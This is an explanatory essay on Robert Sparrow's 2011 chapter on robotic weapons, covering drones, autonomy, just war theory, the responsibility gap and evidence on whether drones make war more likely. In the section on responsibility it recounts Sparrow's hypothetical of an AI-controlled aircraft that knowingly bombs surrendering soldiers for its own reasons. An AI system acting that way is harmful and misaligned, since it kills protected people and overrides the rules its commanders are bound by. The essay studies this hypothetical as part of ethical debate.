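# Robert Sparrow's "Robotic Weapons and the Future of War" (2011)

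## The chapter, its book and the weapons it discusses

"Robotic Weapons and the Future of War" (2011), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow of Monash University in Australia, surveys the ethical problems that armed robots raise. It is chapter seven of *New Wars and New Soldiers*, a collection on military ethics, and runs from page 117 to 133, according to the publications list on Sparrow's website. By 2011 the United States had been firing missiles from pilotless aircraft for about ten years, with crews in Nevada and targets in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan, and a literature on the ethics of such weapons was growing. Sparrow uses the term "unmanned weapon systems" (UMS) for all armed robots with no person aboard, whether someone controls them remotely or they act by themselves. This account of the chapter relies on a review that quotes it, the book's table of contents, and Sparrow's papers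 and interview on the same subject from 2007 to 2010.

### The book and its reception

Tripodi and Wolfendale's *New Wars and New Soldiers*, which contains Sparrow's chapter, grew out of a workshop in Australia. The Australian Research Council and a body called GovNet funded the workshop, which brought together academics, military officers and members of the public. According to Pejcinovic's *Book Review* for the Australian Army, the participants wanted to know how armed forces should use force in places full of civilians, where a soldier often cannot tell friend from foe. The book has fourteen chapters in five parts, on just war theory, humanitarian intervention, new technologies, new actors such as mercenaries and military anthropologists, and the behaviour and training of soldiers. The part on technology has only two chapters, Sparrow's and a case study of neurowarfare by Nicholas Evans.

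Sparrow was closer to the project than invited contributors usually are. He shared a research council grant with Jessica Wolfendale, one of the two editors, and the philosopher Tony Coady, and all three have chapters in the book. In a footnote to *Building a Better WarBot* (2008), Sparrow described that paper as a small portion of "a much larger manuscript" on robotic weapons, which the same grant supported. The 2011 chapter probably draws on that manuscript too. If so, it is largely a digest of several years' work, which is a good reason to read it alongside the earlier papers.

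Reviewers mostly wrote about Tripodi and Wolfendale's collection as a whole. Pejcinovic thought the part on technology raised some of the book's toughest ethical questions, and compared them with the objections of medieval knights, who wanted to ban the bow because it took the skill out of killing and let the killer stay anonymous. The review quotes one sentence of Sparrow's, a worry that distance will lead operators to kill too lightly, but doesn't assess his argument. Its only real complaint is that the book lacks a conclusion and so reads like a slightly long special issue of a journal. Even so, Pejcinovic called the book essential for the military profession and for academics who work on the ethics of modern conflict. The publisher's page quotes similar praise from the *Australian Defence Force Journal*, which commended the book to senior leaders in particular. The Australian Army's professional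 development site put it on the extended reading list for majors, lieutenant colonels and senior warrant officers. Academic journals were slow to review *New Wars and New Soldiers*. Rovie (2013) reviewed it in *Political Studies Review*, and Lira (2017) in *Public Integrity*, six years after it came out.

### The weapons of about 2010

Of the three American systems that recur in Sparrow's writing of this period, the Predator is the most important. It began as a surveillance aircraft, but the United States armed it, and its missile strikes during the invasion of Afghanistan drew wide publicity. By the time of *Predators or Plowshares?* (Sparrow 2009), it was also operating in Iraq, Pakistan and northern Africa. A crew in Nevada could fly an entire combat tour without leaving the state. Because crews worked in shifts, only refuelling and maintenance limited how long the aircraft could operate.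 It flew so high and so quietly that the people below might not know they were being watched. Each one cost more than $4.5 million, and Sparrow suspected that commanders had already put soldiers at risk to recover a downed one because of its price.

Global Hawk, the second aircraft, is a spy plane. It is relevant because it showed how much flying a machine could do on its own. Sparrow (2007) explained in *Killer Robots* that aircraft of this generation, unlike older remotely piloted ones, can take off, reach their objective and return with little or no human control.

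Future Combat Systems was a US Army programme that existed largely on paper. The Army wanted to replace its main battle tank with a "system of systems" that would fit in the hold of a C-130 transport plane and reach any part of the world quickly. Many of the components, perhaps all, were to be able to operate without a crew, including scouts on the ground and in the air, and aircraft and artillery for fire support. Sparrow thought the press had some justification for calling it a robot army. The target date was 2012, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. The programme fits his later remark that there is often an enormous gap between what arms manufacturers promise and what they deliver, especially with robots.

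On the ground, the actual growth was in small machines, many of them for bomb disposal. P. W. Singer reported in *Excerpt from the Book*, a passage from his study *Wired for War*, that American forces entered Iraq in 2003 with no ground robots. They had 150 by the end of 2004 and 2,400 by the end of 2005, and projections for the end of 2008 went as high as 12,000. Sparrow also listed Israel, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, China and India among the countries developing or deploying unmanned systems.

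In 2007 Sparrow wrote that armed forces wanted robotic weapons because robots seemed likely to achieve military results without politically unacceptable casualties, and because planners expected them to cost much less than crewed equipment. He was more caustic in *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, a 2010 interview for a volume that Gerhard Dabringer edited in Vienna. There he called the demand for robots a perverse result of the success of anti-war movements, which had made it hard for governments to keep public support once soldiers came home dead. He also blamed the novelty of robots and the fact that spending on equipment enriches firms that fund political campaigns, while spending on personnel does not. He doubted that the weapons would prove as useful as their buyers hoped, and said the Predator was "precisely the wrong weapon" for winning over the population of Afghanistan.

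Sparrow did not oppose military robots as such. He thought it wrong not to use a robot to clear mines or defuse bombs where one could do the job, and he thought the same of armed systems under human control. In his view, using a Predator will often be a duty if the alternative is to endanger a person for the same result, provided there is no other ethical objection. The argument is over how much such objections rule out.

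### Teleoperated, automatic and autonomous weapons

The word "autonomous" causes much confusion in this debate, and Sparrow's own use of it shifted. In 2007 he counted cruise missiles, torpedoes and the Predator among existing "autonomous weapon systems", while noting that the label often means only that a weapon can find its way to a target after launch. In the 2010 interview he distinguished three cases by who is responsible for a death.

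A *teleoperated* weapon is controlled remotely. In Sparrow's example, the Predator, a human being uses the machine to kill and bears the responsibility. An *automatic* weapon, such as a landmine, reacts to its surroundings without anyone controlling it at that moment. People might say loosely that a mine "chose" to explode, but they blame whoever laid it, ordered it laid or designed it. Sparrow held that responsibility works the same way for a robot with a very sophisticated computer that tracks and attacks targets, so long as the machine lacks consciousness and volition. Responsibility becomes a new kind of problem only in the remaining case, where people would want to say that the robot itself decided to kill, and no military robot of the time was close to being such a machine.

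Sparrow's 2016 article, *Robots and Respect*, does not follow this scheme. It describes robots that can "select and attack targets without the direct oversight of a human operator", and distinguishes them from remotely piloted drones. This is now the usual sense of an autonomous weapon system (AWS), and it is much broader than the interview's third case. For example, LOCAAS, an American munition that Sparrow described in 2007, was designed to search an area of 33 square miles, identify a target and choose one of three warhead settings for the attack. It is autonomous under the 2016 wording, but a clever landmine by the interview's reasoning.

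The difference matters because different moral arguments apply to different machines. Worries about killing without risk, or about soldiers no longer needing courage, arise even with a remote-controlled Predator. Doubts about whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian arise once software picks the target. The strict form of the puzzle about responsibility arises only if the machine has something like a mind.

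Sparrow did not expect teleoperation to last, however. When he contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems for his 2007 paper, the manager was quick to insist that a human operator would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow thought there were strong military reasons to remove the operator, because an enemy can attack the satellite link that a remote-controlled weapon depends on, and combat may become too fast for a human operator. By 2010 he was calling the promise of a permanent human "in the loop" a politically expedient fiction.

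### The just war vocabulary

Sparrow argues within just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how war may be fought. The theory has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war, for instance whether a state has a just cause. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct during the war and binds soldiers on both sides, whether or not their cause is just.

The debate about robots relies mainly on two rules of conduct, discrimination and proportionality. Discrimination requires attackers to aim only at legitimate military targets and never at civilians. A soldier who is trying to surrender is no longer a legitimate target either, so attackers can't apply the rule by looking at uniforms alone. Proportionality requires that the harm an attacker expects to cause civilians not be excessive for the military gain. *Building a Better WarBot* gives the example of an enemy firing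 a mortar from a hospital car park. The mortar is a military target, so attacking it can satisfy discrimination, but the attack may still kill too many people to be proportionate.

### What the chapter gathers up

Before he turned to weapons, Sparrow had written about hypothetical artificial minds and the ethics of robot pets such as Sony's Aibo. While reading about robotics for his work on robot pets, he noticed how much of the research the military was funding. This led first to *Killer Robots*, in which he considers only who should be held responsible for a war crime that an autonomous weapon commits. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons because nobody could fairly be held responsible. He also lists questions he does not address, including how robots will affect the "threshold of conflict", meaning how much provocation or expected gain it takes before a state uses force.

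*Predators or Plowshares?* turned to that threshold and argued that robots make war more likely and should therefore be subject to arms control. It also ended with a list of issues that Sparrow had no space to discuss: how easily governments can hide robotic campaigns from the public, the growth of lopsided wars, and the problems of responsibility and discrimination.

*Building a Better WarBot*, published online in December 2008 and in print the following June, is written for engineers. Its most original argument is that robots can endanger soldiers as well as protect them. Troops may walk into a minefield that a robot has wrongly cleared. A commander may send people to rescue an expensive machine. A government may start a war believing that robots can finish it, then find that they cannot. Better engineering helps less than one might hope, because a more capable robot costs more, which makes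 rescuing it more tempting, and because commanders will send it on more ambitious missions.

Near the start of that paper Sparrow listed the larger questions he was putting off:

- Will robots make conflict more likely by promoting the idea of war without casualties?
- Will they encourage asymmetric warfare, because only the most advanced militaries can win a conventional battle?
- What becomes of just war theory if a state can fight without risking its soldiers, and what does the theory have to say about war of that kind?
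- Will there be an "arms race to autonomy" that forces states to let their weapons act alone?
- Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills?

Sparrow wrote that he had already dealt with some of this and hoped to deal with the rest in future. When he later reprinted the paper in a handbook, he replaced the statement of that hope with references to his own work from 2007, 2009, 2011, 2012 and 2013. The chapter is the only item on robots from 2011 in his list of publications, so he evidently thought it dealt with some of what remained.

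Sparrow had already written full papers on some of the five questions, covering responsibility in 2007 and both the risk of war and the pressure towards autonomy in 2009. He had not written one on war without risk, though the 2010 interview suggests that it was the question most on his mind. He said in the interview that he had counted "at least 23 distinct ethical issues" in the use of robotic weapons. He did not list them, but he ranked the main ones. The most important was what the Yale legal scholar Paul Kahn calls riskless warfare, in which one side can kill without exposing its own forces to danger. Next came the threshold of conflict and the chance of accidental war, then the effect on military culture and the "warrior virtues", and last the problems that will arise as machines take over decisions about targets.

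The interview, from the year before, covers the same ground as the chapter and is the nearest thing to an outline of it, though it is not a reliable guide to every detail. Sparrow told his interviewer that the common complaint about "killing at a distance" was rather weak, because crossbows and cruise missiles already allow it. He added that drone operators might even be more reluctant to kill than artillery gunners, since they usually see what happens to the target. The sentence that Pejcinovic quotes from the chapter takes the danger of distance more seriously. Perhaps Sparrow had changed his mind, or perhaps he thought the worry was real but not unique to robots, which is roughly what he had argued in *Building a Better WarBot*.

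The ranking includes military culture, which was not on the 2008 list, although the 2008 paper discusses the strain on operators at length. Sparrow wrote about military culture for years afterwards, publishing "War without Virtue?" in 2013 and "Drones, Courage, and Military Culture" in 2015. He returned to Kahn's problem in a 2021 chapter titled "Riskless Warfare Revisited".

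## Arguments from just war theory: killing without risk, discrimination and responsibility

### Killing without risk

Kahn's short 2002 essay, "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare", begins by asking why a soldier may kill an enemy soldier who has done nothing wrong as an individual, perhaps an unwilling conscript, without anyone calling it murder. Kahn argues that this is permissible because the two endanger each other. He writes that combatants have a right to harm one another only while they "stand in a relationship of mutual risk", a line the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) quote in *Just War and Robots' Killings*.

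If permission to kill in war depends on mutual risk, it lapses when one side is safe. A Predator crew in Nevada is in no danger from the people on its screens. Sparrow said in the 2010 interview that the footage "looks a lot like shooting fish in a barrel", and asked what makes these people legitimate targets and others not. An armed member of the Taliban may want to kill Americans, but so may an unarmed supporter, and neither can reach the crew. Kahn concludes that the safe side must justify killing as police do. It may not kill people just for belonging to the other side. It needs a reason that applies to the individual, which for Kahn is involvement in war crimes at the time, and it must take much more care of bystanders than soldiers usually do. Sparrow took this as a standard for judging drone strikes but did not expect armies to adopt it. He thought they were much more likely to use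 robots to kill people they shouldn't.

Sparrow also doubted that the idea of a threat is enough to support Kahn's argument. Just war theory lets an army attack enemy soldiers in their sleep. A sleeping soldier threatens nobody at that moment; at most, he might wake up and attack tomorrow. So even ordinary war permits killing people who are only a hypothetical threat. Sparrow thought there was still a difference between an enemy who could hurt us later and one who wants to hurt us but lacks the capacity, though he admitted that he was still trying to work out what that difference amounts to.

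Another problem is that Kahn's argument applies fully only when every soldier on one side is out of reach, and Sparrow stated it for the case where robots have replaced all of our troops. In Afghanistan in 2010, tens of thousands of American soldiers were on the ground, and a fighter whom a Predator killed might have attacked them the next week. Pakistan fits the condition better, but even there the target may have been a danger to somebody. On the usual account of self-defence, a person who poses an unjust threat loses the right not to be killed, and a third party may step in to stop him. Few people object when a police marksman shoots a hostage-taker from a rooftop at no risk to himself. This is a good defence of riskless killing, but it makes the justification for each death depend on what that person was doing or about to do, which is close to what Kahn was asking for.

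In "Moral Predators" (2010), Bradley Strawser argued that using drones can be a duty. He held that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve a good end in a way that safer means cannot. If a military action is justified and a drone can carry it out as well as a pilot, the commander should therefore send the drone. Strawser saw no obligation to give an unjust enemy a fair fight. Simpson and Müller count his paper among the convincing replies to Kahn.

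Sparrow accepted much of this. He thought it would often be obligatory to use Predators, and he mentioned attacks on enemy air defences as another case where it may be wrong not to use a robot. But he separated the ethics of using an existing weapon from the ethics of developing it. A commander who has a Predator may have a duty to use it even if the state should never have built it, for instance because such weapons make war more likely. Strawser's principle also doesn't settle who may be killed, because it applies only to attacks that are already justified on other grounds. Kahn's argument is not a reason to put pilots in danger so that they earn the right to shoot.

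### Discrimination and the tank

Sparrow saw no special difficulty in telling soldiers from civilians as long as a person decides when to fire. His doubts begin when software makes that decision. His best example is an enemy main battle tank, which ought to be an easy target to identify because it is large, has a distinctive shape, and no civilian drives one. But recognising a tank is not enough to establish that attacking it is permissible. The crew may have surrendered, the tank may be too badly damaged to threaten anyone, or it may have just started towing a bus full of schoolchildren.

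In the first two cases the tank has stopped being a legitimate target, so an attack fails the test of discrimination. The bus case raises a problem of proportionality, because the tank is still a military target but destroying it would kill too many children. Better cameras help in all three cases up to a point. They help less with Sparrow's next point, that whether something is a legitimate target often depends on what the enemy intends, and that judging those intentions takes some knowledge of history and politics.

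Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the opposite case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He began with how badly people behave in combat. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot doesn't get frightened or angry, and it has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, where a nervous soldier at a checkpoint might shoot first. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them. The robot would only have to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly.

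Sparrow liked Arkin but called his project "an obvious non-starter", plausible only to someone with a narrow and mechanical view of ethics. He said no philosopher has ever found a formula that determines what is ethical, and he would be surprised if an engineer managed it. This objection is less decisive than it sounds, because Arkin only needs a machine that breaks the laws of war less often than a tired nineteen-year-old soldier, who might also misread the situation. Sparrow's practical objection is stronger. He argued that robots were nowhere near able to recognise the relevant circumstances and showed no sign of becoming able to. That was fair in 2010, but it is now out of date in one respect, since current AI models can describe a photograph of a tank towing a bus without much trouble.

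It is unclear how reliably a weapon would distinguish legitimate targets from others in smoke, under jamming, or when an enemy is trying to fool it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that developers train such systems rather than program them, and that nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike those they were trained in. The group accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, but it is worried because proposals now extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities.

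Sparrow always allowed exceptions for narrow roles, such as firing back at enemy guns, where one can define the target to exclude civilians. Simpson and Müller's longer list covers air combat, underwater warfare, space and nearly uninhabited land. They also thought it feasible that, within a decade, robots would accurately distinguish armoured vehicles and artillery from ordinary vehicles, and even identify Islamic State's pickup trucks with mounted guns. Some machines have long chosen targets within a narrow class. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area until someone switches on an air defence radar, then crashes into the radar.

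A Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what can go wrong even with a simple class of target. According to Moffett (*Faster, not wiser*, 2026), the drones' software had learned to find fuel canisters, which the Russians had identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. Interviewed for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow was not convinced that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both gas cylinders as the target and the service station to aim at. To him, the news was that the Russians had killed civilians and that the drone used a chip almost anyone could buy.

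Whichever label is right, the immediate cause of the deaths was a flying error. The worse failure of discrimination was human and came earlier, when somebody decided that the drone could treat anything it identified as a fuel canister as a target. A canister at a petrol station is not a military target merely because it holds fuel, and Moffett thinks that treating all of them as targets is probably a war crime. The same problem arises with tanks, though a canister is a much less military object.

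Much recent criticism is about software that advises people but leaves the firing to them. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, complains that AI companies' promises about fully autonomous weapons set a low bar and distract from the tools they are now helping to build to select, prioritise and validate targets. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that such tools are a concern because people tend to trust a machine's output, often cannot see how it was produced, and may accept a probability in place of the judgement that the law requires. If so, Sparrow was too relaxed in 2010 about systems with a human in the loop.

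Some people are also trying to do roughly what Arkin wanted. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (August 2026) describes a programme to score how likely a target is to be a civilian and whether the expected civilian deaths are "worth it". It objects that just war theory requires a human to make these judgements. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, comes to a similar view from experience, beginning with a firefight his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. Ramos concedes Arkin's premise in his title, that soldiers make terrible mistakes, but still argues for human judgement. A comparison of error rates between machines and soldiers in the same conditions would settle the matter, but one strike and a number of warnings can't supply it.

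### Who answers for a robot's killing

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender but bombs them for a reason, perhaps because prisoners are expensive to guard or because the bombing will frighten others. A human pilot who did this would be tried for war crimes, and Sparrow asked who should be tried when an AI does it.

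Sparrow thought somebody must be responsible for a death in war, because accepting that responsibility is the least an army owes its enemy. In his view, killing people with no one answerable treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because the rules of war have little effect if nobody can be prosecuted for breaking them. He suggested that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

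In Sparrow's two simpler cases, the remote-controlled weapon and the landmine, a person is responsible. The machine in his story fits neither case. He considered three candidates for responsibility and rejected each.

The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, the buyer has accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

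Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow thought this fair for existing weapons but unfair once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold someone responsible is to treat them as someone who can properly be praised or blamed, and so rewarded or punished, and Sparrow assumed that punishment must involve suffering. One could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would satisfy a grieving relative unless the robot suffered in a way that could also move people to pity. Such a robot would count morally as a person. Sending it to war would then save nobody, since its death would matter as much as a soldier's. The Gradient's *Reasons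 to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest statement.

Sparrow uses child soldiers to illustrate the problem of who is responsible for what intelligent weapons do, usually called the responsibility gap. Children make real choices in battle, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children don't understand enough to be held responsible. Sparrow expected intelligent weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

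By 2010 Sparrow had a fallback position, which was that if armies do use such weapons, they must hold a human being responsible at all times through strict liability. The commander would then answer for every death, whether or not he was at fault. This is unfair to the commander, as Sparrow had said in 2007. When human troops commit a crime against orders, a commander who took all feasible steps to prevent it can pass the responsibility to them, but a machine can't be held responsible. Sparrow still thought strict liability was better than having no one responsible.

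Simpson and Müller dispute the comparison of robots with children. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that he and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. They would be responsible even if their cause were good, because it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent in the same way, however close the learner is to passing the test. So the fact that a robot is nearly autonomous does not excuse the people who deploy it.

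The reply works against the claim that near-autonomy alone excuses a commander. But it depends on the commander having been negligent, and an officer who uses a well-tested robot within its limits has not been. Simpson and Müller accept this. They compare weapons with bridges, which engineers build to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps away a sound bridge, the deaths are tragic but no one is to blame. Likewise, it might be permissible to use a robot that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants. Nobody would then be to blame for the attacks on civilians, though somebody might still owe compensation.

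They argue that whether that is acceptable depends on how the weapon redistributes risk. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each have a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 will die. A government could halve the risk for everyone, and 20 would die. Or it could almost remove the risk for 19 million people while making it five times worse for the remaining million, and only 11 would die. Most people find this second plan unfair because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. An army that replaces its soldiers with robots may seem to do the same thing to the enemy's civilians.

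Simpson and Müller answer that civilians in a war zone already run a risk, r1, of being unjustly killed by human soldiers. If a force that includes robots exposes them to a lower risk, r2, the civilians gain too. In Lenman's population, this would be like removing the risk for 10 million people and halving it for the other 10 million, which leaves 10 deaths and makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller therefore argue for regulating killer robots rather than banning them, and would allow their use only if r2 is lower than r1 and as low as technology allows.

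The weak point is the baseline, which assumes that human soldiers would otherwise fight the same war. If having robots leads a government into a war it would have avoided, civilians would have faced almost no risk without the robots, so the robots cannot make them safer. Simpson and Müller acknowledge this objection and call it serious.

The two sides disagree less about responsibility than they appear to. Sparrow conceded in 2007 that accidents happen in war and that sometimes no one can justly be held responsible, but he objected to weapons for which this is *typically* so. That objection would not apply to a robot that usually kills the people its commander meant it to kill and rarely makes a mistake for which no one is to blame. His argument is therefore strongest against machines with something like a will of their own, and much weaker against the autonomous weapons that armies are building.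 In "The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI" (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026), Elke Schwarz similarly holds that responsibility in war remains with humans. She would rather ask whether present policy is leading to a more violent future than ask what would make the weapons legal.

### From responsibility to respect

The idea that killing must show respect for the enemy lasted longer than the puzzle about robot war criminals. It comes from Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at that person as a subject, in a way that he or she could recognise. Nagel used this mainly to explain who may be attacked, and Sparrow applied it to the weapon as well. Simpson and Müller trace the idea from a footnote in *Killer Robots* to pages 124 and 125 of the 2011 chapter, where Sparrow develops it.

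They doubt that the argument from disrespect can support a ban. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as Nagel noted about punching someone in the mouth. Artillery kills strangers from miles away, and only people who romanticise chivalry now consider that insulting. They expect people to get used to robots in the same way, as shoppers got used to self-checkout tills.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow conceded that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics had allowed, and that the theoretical basis for calling such weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than some critics had claimed. He still thought that basis strong enough to require a ban on developing and deploying them. But if robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same operation, it is hard to see how respect could require sending the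 soldiers.

Sparrow has since written a sequel to *Robots and Respect*, titled *Robots and Respect Revisited: From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*. It is almost certainly from 2026, because the journal that published the original is marking its fortieth volume with essays by the original authors revisiting its most cited articles, and it lists AI in warfare among the subjects (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026). The subtitle shifts the focus from single weapons to whole operations. Sparrow and Adam Henschke had already argued in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* that in future teams of people and machines, the AI is likely to direct the people. Sparrow had raised a small version of the problem in 2007, using the example of a fighter pilot whose computer marks aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but if the computer was wrong, the pilot isn't obviously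 the one to blame.

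## Do robotic weapons make war more likely? Models, surveys and the record of drone use

Simpson and Müller's defence of killer robots compares the danger to civilians with and without robots in the same war. In *Predators or Plowshares?*, Sparrow argued that some wars would not happen if governments had no robots. He thought this was a stronger reason for arms control than worries about killing at a distance. Robots might lead a government to choose a war it would otherwise have avoided, or they might start a war without any government deciding to. Researchers have tested the first possibility far more than the second.

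### Choosing war and stumbling into it

Sparrow thought that a government might be much more willing to go to war if it could fight mainly with robots and so avoid the political damage of dead soldiers. He called war without casualties an illusion. The illusion makes the problem worse, because a government that believes in it will underestimate the losses a war will bring.

Robotic weapons could also lead to war by accident, because they can stay in position for so long. When Sparrow was writing, American researchers were working on refuelling drones in flight, and the US Navy hoped that robot submarines would operate in waters too shallow for crewed ones. A state could therefore keep armed robots loitering permanently just outside a rival's airspace and territorial waters. An attack from that close would leave the rival very little time to work out what was happening, so it might mobilise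 on mere suspicion and bring about a war that neither side wanted. The rival would probably also send its own robots to shadow the first ones, and more encounters would create more chances for a misread manoeuvre to escalate.

The danger grows if the machines decide when to fire, because one bad decision by a robot could then start a war. Sparrow expected competition to push states towards autonomous weapons even if none wanted them, because such weapons need no radio link and don't wait for a person to react. He predicted that unmanned systems would eventually beat crewed ones so reliably that a state would have to field autonomous weapons or accept a severe disadvantage. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state is better off automating whatever its rivals do, but all may end up worse off than if none had automated.

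In 2016 Sparrow reported that people in the US military, which had once been quick to disown autonomous weapons, were speculating about using them extensively. Jamming in Ukraine has since led both sides to fit drones with software that can finish an attack after the link to the operator fails. This supports his prediction only in part, because letting software steer a drone through the last stretch of a wartime attack is a much smaller step than letting it open fire during a peacetime patrol.

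### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government fights whenever it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. It wants something worth 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of winning it, so its expected gain is 60. All the numbers here are invented.

| Cost of the war | No robots | Robots save soldiers | Robots cause less offence abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Diplomatic damage | 30 | 30 | 5 |
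| Public anger over dead soldiers | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| Does the government fight for an expected gain of 60? | No | Yes | Yes |

Without robots, the government expects losses of 80 from the war and a gain of 60, so it does not fight. If robots prevent most of the soldiers' deaths, the expected losses fall to 55 and the government fights. Any government in the same position with an expected gain between 55 and 80 would do the same. If the robots turn out not to prevent those deaths, the losses are still 80 and the government is 20 worse off than if it had not fought.

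This calculation applies whether or not the war is just, so it covers a war to end a massacre as well as one to seize a neighbour's oilfield. The philosophers Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu therefore argued that drones could make humanitarian interventions more likely, and gave the Clinton administration's decision to stay out of Rwanda as an example of how fear of casualties can prevent them. Di Nucci (2017), in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, accepts their argument but points out that it establishes only that a lower threshold is not always bad. Whether it is bad overall depends on what other wars it would permit, and even a count of wars would miss many targeted killings, because many people don't regard them as war.

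Di Nucci's own objection is that drones may lower the threshold for war by reducing diplomatic damage rather than by saving soldiers. In a 2013 speech defending drone strikes, President Obama warned that conventional operations would make Americans look like "occupying armies" and might set off an international crisis. If drones reduce that damage, as in the last column of the table, the threshold falls just as far. It could fall even if the country using drones loses more of its own people, because enemies who cannot reach its soldiers attack its civilians instead. Di Nucci says he has no evidence that this happens. But if he is right about diplomacy, surveys of how the public feels about casualties don't measure what lowers the threshold.

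The example also leaves out the enemy, who can make concessions to avoid a war. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe the usual theory, in which states bargain based on the losses they expect from fighting. With robots, the government in the example expects a net gain of only 5 from fighting, so it should prefer any concession worth more than that. Its enemy expects to lose 60, in addition to the harm it would suffer during the war, so it should be glad to make such a concession. Robots may therefore lead to more bullying rather than more fighting. But by reducing the losses from war, they also leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, so a misjudgment by either side is more likely to lead to war.

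### Models and surveys

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a 2023 doctoral dissertation that RAND published in 2026, uses a game-theoretic model of major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chances of success, reducing the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each adds only a little to the incentive to attack. Some improvements might also deter an attack, because the United States' promise to defend the third country would be more credible if it were more likely to win and could mobilise more cheaply.

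Such a model can show which assumptions lead to more war, but not how often those assumptions hold. In the dissertation's evidence on real opinion, robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in the proposed scenario, and moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against Sparrow's idea that fewer casualties make it easier to win public support for war, at least in Russia.

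Most of the survey evidence is American. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, recruited more than 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of twelve mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen, and about 300 people read each story. The attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its purpose was to fight terrorists, punish a state for threatening oil shipments, stop mass killings or protect a foreign government from overthrow.

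People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four purposes, but the gap was small, about the same size as the gap in support between men and women. Support was also higher for drones than for piloted aircraft, except when the purpose was to stop mass killings. That exception is a problem for Beauchamp and Savulescu, who hoped to encourage the use of drones for humanitarian intervention.

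In their 2018 book, Walsh and Schulzke repeated part of the experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, who read about an attack on al-Qaeda bases. The odds of giving the attack the strongest possible support were 28 per cent lower for ground troops than for drones. The odds did not differ reliably between drones and piloted aircraft. In another experiment, 1,000 people each compared five pairs of attack plans. Whether a plan used drones or ground troops affected their preferences less than a high risk of civilian deaths or a good chance of success did.

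In the book, Walsh and Schulzke also tested the temptation that worries Sparrow most directly. They described risky operations for which peaceful alternatives were available, and found that people were no more willing to take the risk when drones would do the fighting. Respondents wanted to try the peaceful options first, regardless of which weapon would be used.

These are good experiments, and they make it hard to believe that drones will make a peaceful public warlike. They are weaker evidence about countries whose pilots are in real danger. Americans had grown used to air wars in which the enemy could rarely shoot anyone down, so removing the pilot changed little for them. The experiments also told people about a planned attack before asking what they thought of it. In practice, people may never hear about an attack and so have no chance to object, and Sparrow feared that robots would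 make it easier for governments to avoid public scrutiny.

### Strikes in Pakistan and Libya

The American drone campaign in Pakistan began in June 2004, though the United States was not officially at war there. According to figures that Walsh and Schulzke collected, the United States carried out two strikes in 2006, four in 2007, about 35 in 2008, just over 50 in 2009 and about 120 in 2010. It is hard to imagine any president sending piloted bombers or raiding parties into Pakistan 120 times in one year.

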